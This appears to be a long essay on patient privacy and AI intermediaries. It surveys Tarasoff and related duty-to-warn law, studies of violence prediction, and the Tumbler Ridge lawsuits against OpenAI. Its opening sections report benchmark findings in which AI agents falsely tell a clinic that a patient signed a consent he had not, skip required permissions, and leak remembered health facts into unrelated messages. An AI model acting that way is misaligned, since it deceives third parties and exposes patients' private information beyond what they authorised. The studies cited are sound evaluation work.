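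The false statement is worse than the disclosure. If the patient's doctor had referred him to the same clinic, implied consent would probably have covered those details. But the clinic relied on a consent that didn't exist, and the patient lost the chance to choose another clinic. The agent could have avoided this by asking one more question. In this world, all 16 runs that reached every outcome included the false confirmation on the form.

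Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save time. Agents read a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. Averaged across models, 29% of the runs in which they read it still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't. Claude Opus 5 completed the most runs, at 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of those it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

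Planning seems to be a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave two models a safe route through each case, the share of runs that achieved every outcome and broke no rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. A real patient's agent won't have such a route, but a developer could write one for common tasks that includes each request for consent as a step.

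The researchers work at Baba, a patient advocacy company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. All the cases come from a single advocacy platform, and the benchmark sets its own consent rules, which can be demanding. In one world, replacing a broken walker involves seven permissions, including one to contact a charity that lends equipment and another to give it the patient's details. The researchers didn't test human advocates, who might also skip some of these permissions, but that wouldn't excuse telling a clinic that a patient has signed something he hasn't.

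Seven interruptions would also annoy most patients, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. An agent could instead list the recipients it expects to contact and what it would tell each one, get one answer for the whole list, and ask again only when a new recipient or a new kind of fact comes up.

### Remembered facts in unrelated messages

An agent with a long memory can also disclose facts that nobody asked for. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the stored memories of 10 invented people, with about 147 facts per person. The models wrote messages for about 46 tasks for each person, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to an emergency department. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

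The researchers ran each task five times and measured violations as the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that the model included. Both figures matter because a model could avoid every violation by saying nothing.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
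| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 was nearly as complete as Qwen-3 32B with far fewer privacy violations, so a model doesn't have to leak as much as Qwen-3 32B did to be useful. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy, it left out necessary facts as well.

The examples include a message to a financial aid office that mentioned a change in someone's blood pressure medication, and one to a bank's loan officer that mentioned how much weight the applicant had lost. Models also shared too much with recipients who needed some medical facts. In appeals to a health insurer, GPT-5 included 90% of the necessary health facts but also revealed 14% of the health facts and 11.2% of the mental health facts that it should have withheld.

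Small risks add up over many messages. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact in each message, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance per message becomes about 33% over 40 messages. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A patient who finds nothing wrong in one letter therefore has little evidence that the next 40 will all be fine.

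These models are now old, and the test put every memory into the prompt with an instruction to consider it, which developers can improve on. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark, partly because many of the memories in CIMemories depend on one another. Grouping memories under headings such as health and finance reduced leakage between areas of life by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Showing the model only memories similar to the question reduced leakage much more, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but models then failed to use a helpful memory 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%. Such an assistant could fail to consider the lithium patient's medication when she asks about a headache.

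Training looks more promising. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to judge what suits each setting kept its violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, down from about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary training for helpfulness can make a model worse at keeping remembered facts out of the wrong messages. A developer should therefore repeat the privacy tests after every round of training, even training unrelated to privacy.

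### When the recipient is another AI agent

An agent that disputes a bill may soon be writing mostly to the insurer's software. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, tested whether models disclose more when they think no person will read their answer. They wrote 222 scenarios, 50 of them in health care, in which someone requested sensitive records. The records and privacy policy stayed the same, but the prompt described the recipient as either a human user or an automated AI agent. They also varied whether the model replied in plain text or in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. The table shows how often the 3,464 responses leaked personal data.

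| Recipient | All fields, plain text | All fields, JSON | Health care, plain text | Health care, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.3% | 82.6% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 71.5% |

The overall rates are high because the researchers designed the requests to extract data. The rate was 12% with ordinary requests. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by 2026, so the difference between the rows is more informative than the rates.

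The paper's title overstates the result. In a follow-up, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary human, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance, so any technical-sounding recipient may have the same effect. Llama 3.3 showed no significant effect in the follow-up.

No clinical norm supports disclosing more to software than to a person. An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence may learn the same facts, for the same purpose, as it could through a human clerk. If anything, the patient's agent should be more careful with software, because it can store and forward a record faster than a clerk can read it.

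### Do norms for AI intermediaries exist yet?

One objection to contextual integrity is that it offers little guidance where norms are missing. This objection is strongest for AI intermediaries, because nobody has settled what a chatbot may tell an insurer's chatbot. A developer that claims to follow the norms may simply be following its own preferences.

Defenders can reply that clinical roles already supply most of the norms. What an insurer, an employer or an emergency doctor may be told does not depend on whether a secretary or an agent writes the letter. The cases above largely support this reply. The norms identify which facts each of these recipients should receive, and the law at least determines who decides about the 15-year-old.

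The research gives the reply weaker support. In PiSAs, human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the benchmark's labels on whether a task required a fact, and with 80.6% of its labels on who could know it. But the scenarios had explicit workplace policies, which make agreement easier. CIMemories had GPT-5 label each fact while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept a label only if all three always agreed. That left about 56 of the 147 facts in each task without a label. Such a strict test probably overstates how much real people would disagree, although one model playing all three people may give matching answers too often.

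The reply doesn't hold for the intermediary itself. When an agent writes to an insurer, the agent's developer also receives the patient's information, and no clinical role is equivalent to a company that keeps a copy of every letter. Clinical norms also rely on a listener who knows who is speaking and keeps patients' histories separate. Chatbots can fail to do either, which is why the shared account and the father's hospital letter are difficult cases.

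An agent's closest existing counterpart is probably the human patient advocate, who also works for the patient and has only the authority the patient gives. On that model, the agent may tell each recipient what the recipient's role requires and the patient has agreed to share. If the norms don't cover a case, the agent should ask the patient. If the patient can't be reached, it should wait unless the delay would endanger her.

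## When clinicians must or may warn others

A patient who means to hurt someone is unlikely to consent to a warning. Many legal systems therefore let a clinician disclose the danger without consent, and some require the clinician to act. The requirement in the United States arose from a killing in California.

### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, but they thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's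 superior then told staff to destroy Moore's letter and notes and to stop trying to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on October 27, shortly after she returned.

These are her parents' allegations. The California Supreme Court assumed they were true in order to decide whether the parents could sue.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974) held that a therapist who decides, or should decide, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give one. It added that the "bungled attempt" to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous. After a rehearing, the court replaced that opinion with *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which imposed a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or telling the police.

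A claim under the 1976 ruling has four elements:

1. The therapist has a special relationship with the dangerous person. Treating a patient is enough, even if the therapist has never met the victim.
2. The patient presents a serious danger of violence, and the therapist recognised it or should have done so by the standards of the profession.
3. The therapist could foresee who the victim would be. A name is unnecessary if "a moment's reflection" would reveal the person's identity.
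4. The therapist failed to take reasonable care to protect that person.

Moore had told the police, which was one of the steps the court listed. But state law made the therapists immune from liability for failing to confine Poddar, so the parents could sue only over the failure to warn.

### The majority and the dissent

People generally have no legal duty to control another person's conduct or to warn anyone that person endangers, but the majority relied on an exception for special relationships. Courts had long held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease, and the majority saw no reason to treat violence differently.

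The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only show the skill of a reasonable professional, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary but called that "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

On confidentiality, the majority concluded that the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It pointed out that California's psychotherapy privilege had contained an exception for dangerous patients since 1965, and it found no sign that earlier limits on the privilege had harmed therapy. It also told therapists to disclose only what was necessary to avert the danger, and to do so discreetly.

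Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted violence. He wrote that holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark dissented. He argued first that a California mental health statute already forbade the warning, so therapists would have to choose between breaking the statute and risking a lawsuit. His main argument was that the duty would increase violence. He expected patients to be less candid, as Kipnis later stressed, some people who need treatment to stay away, and patients whose therapists had exposed them to lose the trust that treatment depends on. He also argued that many patients make threats but very few carry them out, so the duty would disrupt many patients' treatment to guard against a few. He expected therapists afraid of lawsuits to commit harmless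 people to hospital as well.

The majority in Tarasoff said it was speculative to predict that a duty to warn would harm therapy. That was fair in 1976, but the majority had no better evidence for its confidence that warnings would save lives.

### California narrows the duty

In 1983 the California Supreme Court extended the therapist's duty to a child who was sitting beside his mother when a patient shot her. The legislature responded in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which makes therapists liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Court of Appeal later held in *Ewing v. Northridge Hospital Medical Center* that liability depends on whether the therapist actually believed the patient posed a serious risk of grave injury. A California therapist who fails to notice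 a danger that colleagues would have seen is therefore not liable, much as Justice Mosk wanted.

The statute covers threats that "the patient" has communicated, and the parties in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) disputed what that means. Geno Colello, a patient of the therapist David Goldstein, told his father that he was considering harming his ex-girlfriend's new boyfriend, Keith Ewing. The father told Goldstein, who arranged a hospital bed for Colello that evening. A hospital psychiatrist discharged Colello the next day, against Goldstein's advice, and the day after that Colello killed Ewing and himself. Goldstein argued that he had no duty to warn because his patient had never told him of the threat.

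The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a threat reported by a close relative to help with the patient's treatment counts as the patient's own communication. This is sensible because Goldstein had trusted the father enough to arrange the hospital bed. The court left open whether the threat was serious enough to require a warning. A bill that the California Legislature (2005) considered the next year would have covered only threats from "the patient himself or herself", but the version it passed omits those words.

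The legislature also changed what a therapist must do. Under the 1985 law, a therapist met the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. *Assembly Bill No. 733* (2006) turned that into a safe harbour: a therapist who does both is protected from liability, but a therapist may instead take another reasonable step, such as getting the patient into hospital. An amendment that took effect in 2013 renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect". The official summary of the bill describes this as "removing any duty to warn", but the legislature wrote in the amendment that courts should treat it as a change of name only, as the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012) shows.

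California therapists have a separate duty to report a dangerous patient's identity to the police within 24 hours, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, guidance from the state's association of family therapists (CAMFT). The purpose is to get weapons away from the patient.

*Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* questions the idea of a duty to protect. It argues that no state requires therapists to seek a patient's commitment and that a warning always discharges the duty. If so, a therapist can satisfy the law with a phone call that leaves the victim frightened and little safer.

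### Washington widens it and Texas refuses it

During nine years of treatment, Jan DeMeerleer told his psychiatrist, Howard Ashby, about suicidal and homicidal thoughts but never named Rebecca Schiering or her children as targets. At his last appointment with Ashby, in April 2010, DeMeerleer said he had suicidal thoughts but would not act on them, and Ashby continued his medication. In July, after Schiering ended their relationship, DeMeerleer killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself.

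In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that Ashby had a duty to protect all of his patient's "foreseeable" victims, even if the patient had not threatened anyone in particular. The court left it to trial to decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable victims. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), written with the state's hospital and medical associations, notes that this wider class of victims does not apply in involuntary commitment proceedings.

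The decision puts a heavy burden on psychiatrists, who cannot warn people they have no reason to think of, but it does not necessarily require more breaches of confidence. The family's expert mainly criticised Ashby's treatment, saying that he should have assessed DeMeerleer's suicidal thoughts properly and scheduled follow-up appointments. Ashby could have done both without disclosing anything to anyone else.

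In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), by contrast, the Texas Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn. Her notes recorded that her patient felt like killing his stepfather but had decided not to. The hospital discharged him after a week, and within a month he shot his stepfather dead. The court reasoned that the state's confidentiality law barred the psychiatrist from telling the family and only allowed her to tell the police. The law also did not protect therapists who disclosed in good faith. Under a duty to warn, they could have been sued by the patient for disclosing an idle threat or by the victim's family for not disclosing a real one.

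That fear had some basis. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who was liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a *Tarasoff* warning. The Texas *Health and Safety Code*, as amended in 2021, now gives licensed professionals immunity when they tell medical, mental health or police personnel about a probable imminent injury. They still have no duty to report it, and the code still doesn't include the potential victim among the people they may tell.

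Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat and 4 with no such rule. Some statutes require an imminent danger and others a serious one, and a warning that one state requires may be forbidden in another.

### England and Canada

English courts have not adopted a general duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. Their leading case, *W v Egdell* (1989), concerns whether a clinician may warn others. W had shot five people dead and was living in a secure hospital. His solicitors hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support his case for a move towards release. Egdell instead reported that W had a long-standing interest in home-made explosives and might still be dangerous. The solicitors withdrew the application and did not share the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy reached the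 Home Office.

W sued for breach of confidence and lost. The Court of Appeal held that the people who would decide on his release needed to know about a real risk to the public. The danger was not imminent, since W was locked up. Egdell told only the authorities responsible for W, which made the breach easier to justify than a letter to a newspaper would have been.

In *Smith v Jones* (1999), a similar case in the Supreme Court of Canada, a man awaiting sentencing for a violent sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not be told about the plan, he asked a court for permission to disclose it. Solicitor–client privilege, which Canadian courts set aside very reluctantly, protected the man's statements.

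The court allowed the disclosure and set a three-part test, under which the danger must be clear, serious and imminent. A danger is clear if it threatens an identifiable person or group, and serious if it threatens death or serious bodily harm. The court defined imminence by urgency, not by a fixed period. A prisoner's vow to kill someone on his release in three years could meet the test, but a remark made in a flash of anger usually would not. The court counted prostitutes in one neighbourhood as an identifiable group, so the Canadian test covers victims whom California's statute might not.

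Neither psychiatrist was treating the man he reported, so the argument that disclosure drives patients away from care is weaker here. However, a defendant who knows about these rulings may be less frank with an expert hired by his own lawyer.

In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the High Court in London recognised a limited duty to someone other than the patient. The claimant's father was in hospital under a court order after killing her mother when doctors diagnosed him with Huntington's disease. Each child of a parent with this incurable brain disorder has a 50% chance of inheriting it. He refused to let them tell his daughter, who was pregnant. She found out by accident after the birth and later tested positive.

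The judge held that the clinicians had to balance the daughter's interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical confidences. Her relationship with the clinicians was unusually close because she had attended family therapy with her father. She lost because a responsible body of doctors would also have kept the secret and she had not proved that she would have ended the pregnancy. *Egdell* allows a doctor to disclose if the balance favours it, and after *ABC* a doctor can also be liable for failing to weigh the interests properly.

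### HIPAA's exception for threats

HIPAA leaves the decision about a threat largely to clinicians and state law. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a health care organisation may disclose a patient's information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public. The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, and the regulation expressly includes the target. The regulation presumes good faith when the clinician relies on actual knowledge or on a credible report from someone who appears to know, such as the one Goldstein received from Colello's father.

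HIPAA's exception for imminent threats does not create a duty to warn. It also applies only where disclosure is consistent with other law, so it does not let a Texas psychiatrist warn a potential victim when state law forbids it. If state law requires a disclosure, a separate part of HIPAA allows it. That part matters in a case like Poddar's, because he made his threat two months before the killing. HIPAA does not define "imminent", so the exception may not cover such a threat.

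The minimum necessary standard still applies to disclosures under the threat exception. A therapist who warns a patient's former partner may need to tell her that the patient has threatened her and when he might act, but doesn't need to mention his childhood or medication.

### Infection

The case for telling a sexual partner about a patient's HIV is in some ways stronger than the case for a *Tarasoff* warning. An infectious disease can endanger someone even if the patient means no harm, and a test can establish that danger far more reliably than a psychiatrist can predict a murder. The partner can also act on the information by getting tested, starting treatment or taking preventive drugs.

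Still, the law often imposes no duty to warn. Doctors in California may tell a patient's partner about possible exposure to HIV, without identifying the patient, but have no duty to do so. British guidance also permits doctors to inform a partner at risk if the patient has not done so and cannot be persuaded to. In *Thapar*, the Texas Supreme Court cited its earlier ruling that a health care provider had no duty to disclose an HIV test result when a statute forbade it.

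Public health staff usually handle partner notification. They ask the patient for names and then contact each partner without saying who named them. This protects a patient with several partners fairly well, but a contacted woman who has had only one partner in ten years will know at once who named her. Some patients have good reason to fear violence when a partner finds out.

Landis and colleagues tested this approach in a randomised trial in North Carolina, published in 1992. When health workers offered to notify partners, they reached 78 of 157. When patients agreed to notify partners themselves, only 10 of 153 were notified. Leaving the task to patients is therefore a poor way to protect partners, even when the patients are willing. However, the trial tested a voluntary service and many eligible patients declined to take part, so it does not show that warning partners against a patient's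 wishes would work as well.

A patient whose treatment keeps HIV undetectable does not pass it on through sex, so a doctor may now be able to remove the danger to a partner without disclosing anything. The partner may still need a test because of exposure before treatment began.

### Inherited disease

A patient with an inherited disease poses no danger to his adult children, because they already have any harmful gene he passed on. A warning can only help them respond to it. Two American courts disagreed about who should give that warning.

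In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), a woman learned that she had a hereditary thyroid cancer three years after her mother was treated for it. She argued that the doctors should have told her mother that the children needed testing. The Florida Supreme Court held that doctors could owe such a duty for the children's benefit but could satisfy it by warning the patient. The court reasoned that tracking down relatives would be too great a burden and that confidentiality law would usually forbid telling them.

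A New Jersey appeals court went further in *Safer v. Pack* (1996). A surgeon had treated a man for a hereditary condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. The man died when his daughter was ten, and she developed bowel cancer at 36. The court held that the surgeon had to take reasonable steps to make sure the information reached those at risk, and it declined to rule that telling the patient would always be enough.

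The Florida rule is better for most families. A patient who hears that her children need testing will usually tell them, and she decides how they find out. The rule fails when the patient refuses, as the father did in *ABC*, or when the children are too young to be told. In those cases, the value of a warning depends heavily on the disease. Doctors can watch for bowel growths and remove them before they become cancerous, but no treatment stops Huntington's. A warning about Huntington's can help someone decide whether to have children, but many people at risk choose not to take the test, and a doctor who calls with the news takes that choice away.

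### Do these duties save lives?

Killings prevented by warnings leave no record, but researchers can compare states with different laws. The best-known attempt, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), uses the fact that states adopted different duties at different times. Its fixed-effects model controls for lasting differences between states and compares the change in homicide when a state introduced a duty with the change elsewhere.

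Edwards estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. If that rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, a state of 10 million would have about 40 more killings a year. He suggests that patients might forgo treatment that would have prevented violence, as Clark had predicted. The result held in several versions of the model and in falsification tests, which look for effects where the theory predicts none. In an earlier version in his thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, he also analysed killings by people the victim knew, a sensible check because *Tarasoff* duties mostly concern victims who know the patient.

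A full 5% increase in homicides is hard to believe. Suppose people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit one in ten homicides. Their killings would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. If they commit one in 20, roughly the share of violent crime that a large Swedish study attributed to people with severe mental illness, their killings would have to double. Few patients know their state's rule well enough for it to have such an effect, although therapists might also respond to the law by turning dangerous patients away.

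There are other reasons for doubt. Many states adopted these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade was raising homicide much more in some states than in others, and in a fixed-effects model such a difference can look like the effect of a law. Where a state's courts have been unclear, classifying its law is also a matter of judgement. And homicide rates cannot show whether anyone avoided a therapist. Still, the study makes it difficult to claim that mandatory duties have saved many lives, because such an effect should have lowered the estimate.

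### Predicting violence

The value of a duty to warn also depends on how well clinicians can tell which patients are dangerous. Clark cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court ruling forced their transfer to ordinary hospitals, and in the following year only 7 committed or threatened acts dangerous enough to warrant their return. This is striking evidence that the psychiatrists were too cautious, but they were deciding whom to keep in maximum security, not responding to a threat against a particular person.

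Later research found that clinicians predict violence somewhat better than chance. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not raised that concern. For women, the predictions were no better than chance. Structured checklists help mainly by identifying people who are unlikely to be violent. In a review of 73 samples, Fazel and colleagues (2012) found that 91% of people rated low risk for violence committed none, but only 41% of those rated higher risk were violent.

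In an ordinary clinic, where serious violence is much rarer, predictions of violence would be wrong more often than even these modest figures suggest. The clinicians in the emergency department correctly identified about 60% of the patients who became violent and 58% of those who did not. Suppose a therapist with the same accuracy sees 1,000 patients, of whom 10 will seriously attack someone (an invented figure). The therapist would correctly suspect 6 of the 10 but would also suspect about 416 of the other 990, so only 1.4% of the suspicions would be right. If the therapist gave a warning each time, the majority's "reasonable price" would be about 70 needless warnings for every useful one.

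The best argument for California's present rule over the original *Tarasoff* standard is that requiring an explicit threat against a particular person should greatly reduce the number of patients clinicians have to consider. The rule will miss patients like DeMeerleer, who never name a target. For them, closer follow-up is a better response than a warning, because it does little harm when the prediction is wrong. Families can sometimes help. Five years before the killings, DeMeerleer's relatives had taken the guns out of his house after he waited with two loaded weapons for the people who had vandalised his truck.

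## Whether AI assistants and their makers should warn others

Most US states have a rule on what therapists must or may do about a dangerous patient. It is much less clear what an AI company must do when a user types a threat into its chatbot. A federal court in California is now considering that question because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

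In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

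Sixteen days later, OpenAI explained its actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the families suing OpenAI, two of the employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Both claims could be true, since a company can decide that its threshold has not been met after some of its reviewers argued that it had.

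O'Leary also told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, to cover a user who is dangerous but never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the June 2025 account. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would get better at catching banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

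O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in use by then, rechecking old bans against them might have led the company to report this account to the police in time. The letter does not mention any such recheck, though it is an obvious step for any company that lowers its threshold.

### The lawsuits

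Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing some of the victims, filed seven suits in federal court in California on April 29. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

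The province announced its own suit on September 21. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their review team's advice to refer the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested these claims. The second will be hard to prove, because police action in the summer of 2025 would still have had to make a difference eight months later.

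By November 19 OpenAI faced 41 suits. It has made three main arguments against them.

In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. The choice of court could also affect whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The families rely on California's *Tarasoff* decision, while the leading Canadian case, *Smith v Jones*, allowed, but did not require, a psychiatrist to disclose a danger.

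In November OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Holding a company liable for words does raise a free speech question, so the First Amendment argument has some force against the families' complaints about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, because failing to call them is not speech in any ordinary sense.

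The court had not announced a decision on any of these arguments by December 5, 2026. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on December 3, however, that most of the chat logs should become public on December 8, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had objected, arguing in part that a federal law, the Stored Communications Act, prohibits disclosing users' communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, Owen reports.

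OpenAI is also resisting an inquiry in Canada. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce documents about the shooting, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Applying *Tarasoff* to an AI company

*Tarasoff* requires a special relationship with the dangerous person, which is the hardest element for the families to prove. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

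OpenAI is right about the licence, but it may still have had a duty to warn. The *Tarasoff* court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and courts can recognise new special relationships. In 2018, for example, the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect their students from foreseeable violence in class. That decision helps the families only a little, because the university had a relationship with the victim, while OpenAI had one only with the killer.

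OpenAI could also argue that it has little control over its users, since it can close an account but can't change someone's medication or find them a hospital bed. But Poddar's psychologist had little control over an outpatient, and the court still found a duty. The more important difference is that a therapist agrees to treat a particular person, while OpenAI lets almost anyone sign up for ChatGPT.

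An assistant in a hospital's patient portal does not raise this difficulty, because the hospital's clinicians already have a relationship with the patient, which continues when she uses the assistant.

The families have a much better case on knowledge. California now holds therapists liable only if they actually believed that the patient was dangerous. If two reviewers believed it, the court would have to decide whether their belief counts as the company's or only the final decision does. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, which favours the families.

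Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the second account until after the shooting. ChatGPT processed the account's messages, but a model processing a threat is not the same as a person believing it. If courts treated the two as equivalent, a company would legally know everything that hundreds of millions of people had typed. If courts counted only what staff had read, companies would have a reason to read less. A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

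The third element, a foreseeable victim, depends on what the chats contain. A threat against "people at my school" names nobody, and a California court might decide that it does not identify a victim. Under *Smith v Jones*, the school's students and staff would probably count as an identifiable group.

A different case against OpenAI fits this element better. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing as Jane Doe says the company knew her stalker was dangerous but warned none of the people named in his chats. OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". Her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), also alleges that GPT-4o's design created a foreseeable risk of harm to "identifiable individuals".

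Finally, *Tarasoff* assumes that therapists have some competence in judging danger, and holds them to the standard of their profession. Chat reviewers have no such professional standard. They can't examine the user, speak to the family or tell from someone's manner whether a remark was a joke. But they do have the user's exact words, sometimes over many months, and people may type things they would never say to a psychiatrist. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

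The company's position is most like a therapist's once a staff member has read a specific threat and believed it. A duty that began at that point would be defensible, but not a duty to find every dangerous user, because such users are so rare.

### How many warnings would be wrong?

As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence, and that an automated detector catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags will be dangerous.

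Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. If they keep 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, they will refer about 86 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones to the police. About 46% of the referrals will be right, and the company will miss 14 of the 100 dangerous users. At 15 minutes a conversation, the reviews would take a manageable 2,500 hours or so, about a year and a half of one person's time.

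The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others.

| Assumption changed | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Detector catches only 50% of dangerous users | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false alarms | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
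| Only 10 users are planning violence | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Missing half of the dangerous users reduces the accuracy of a detector's referrals less than flagging slightly too many harmless people does. A company that advertises only the share of dangerous users its detector catches therefore leaves out the more important figure, which is the share of harmless people it flags.

The number of false flags also depends on whether the 0.1% applies to users or to conversations. If each user has 100 conversations and the detector makes independent mistakes in 0.1% of them, it will wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless users, roughly 950,000 people, at least once. Reviewers with the same 1% error rate would then refer about 9,500 of them.

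The assumption about the reviewers is probably the most optimistic. In the study by Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, clinicians who had met their patients still expected violence from 42% of those who turned out not to be violent. With the same error rate, reviewers would refer about 4,200 harmless users. The comparison is harsh, because many false alarms, such as a scene from a crime novel or a question about the news, should be easy to dismiss. But the remaining cases would involve angry and frightened people whose intentions are hard to judge.

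A wrong referral can also do harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was venting about a former boss. For a patient with a psychiatric history, that visit could end in an unnecessary hospital stay or create a police record that comes up in a custody case.

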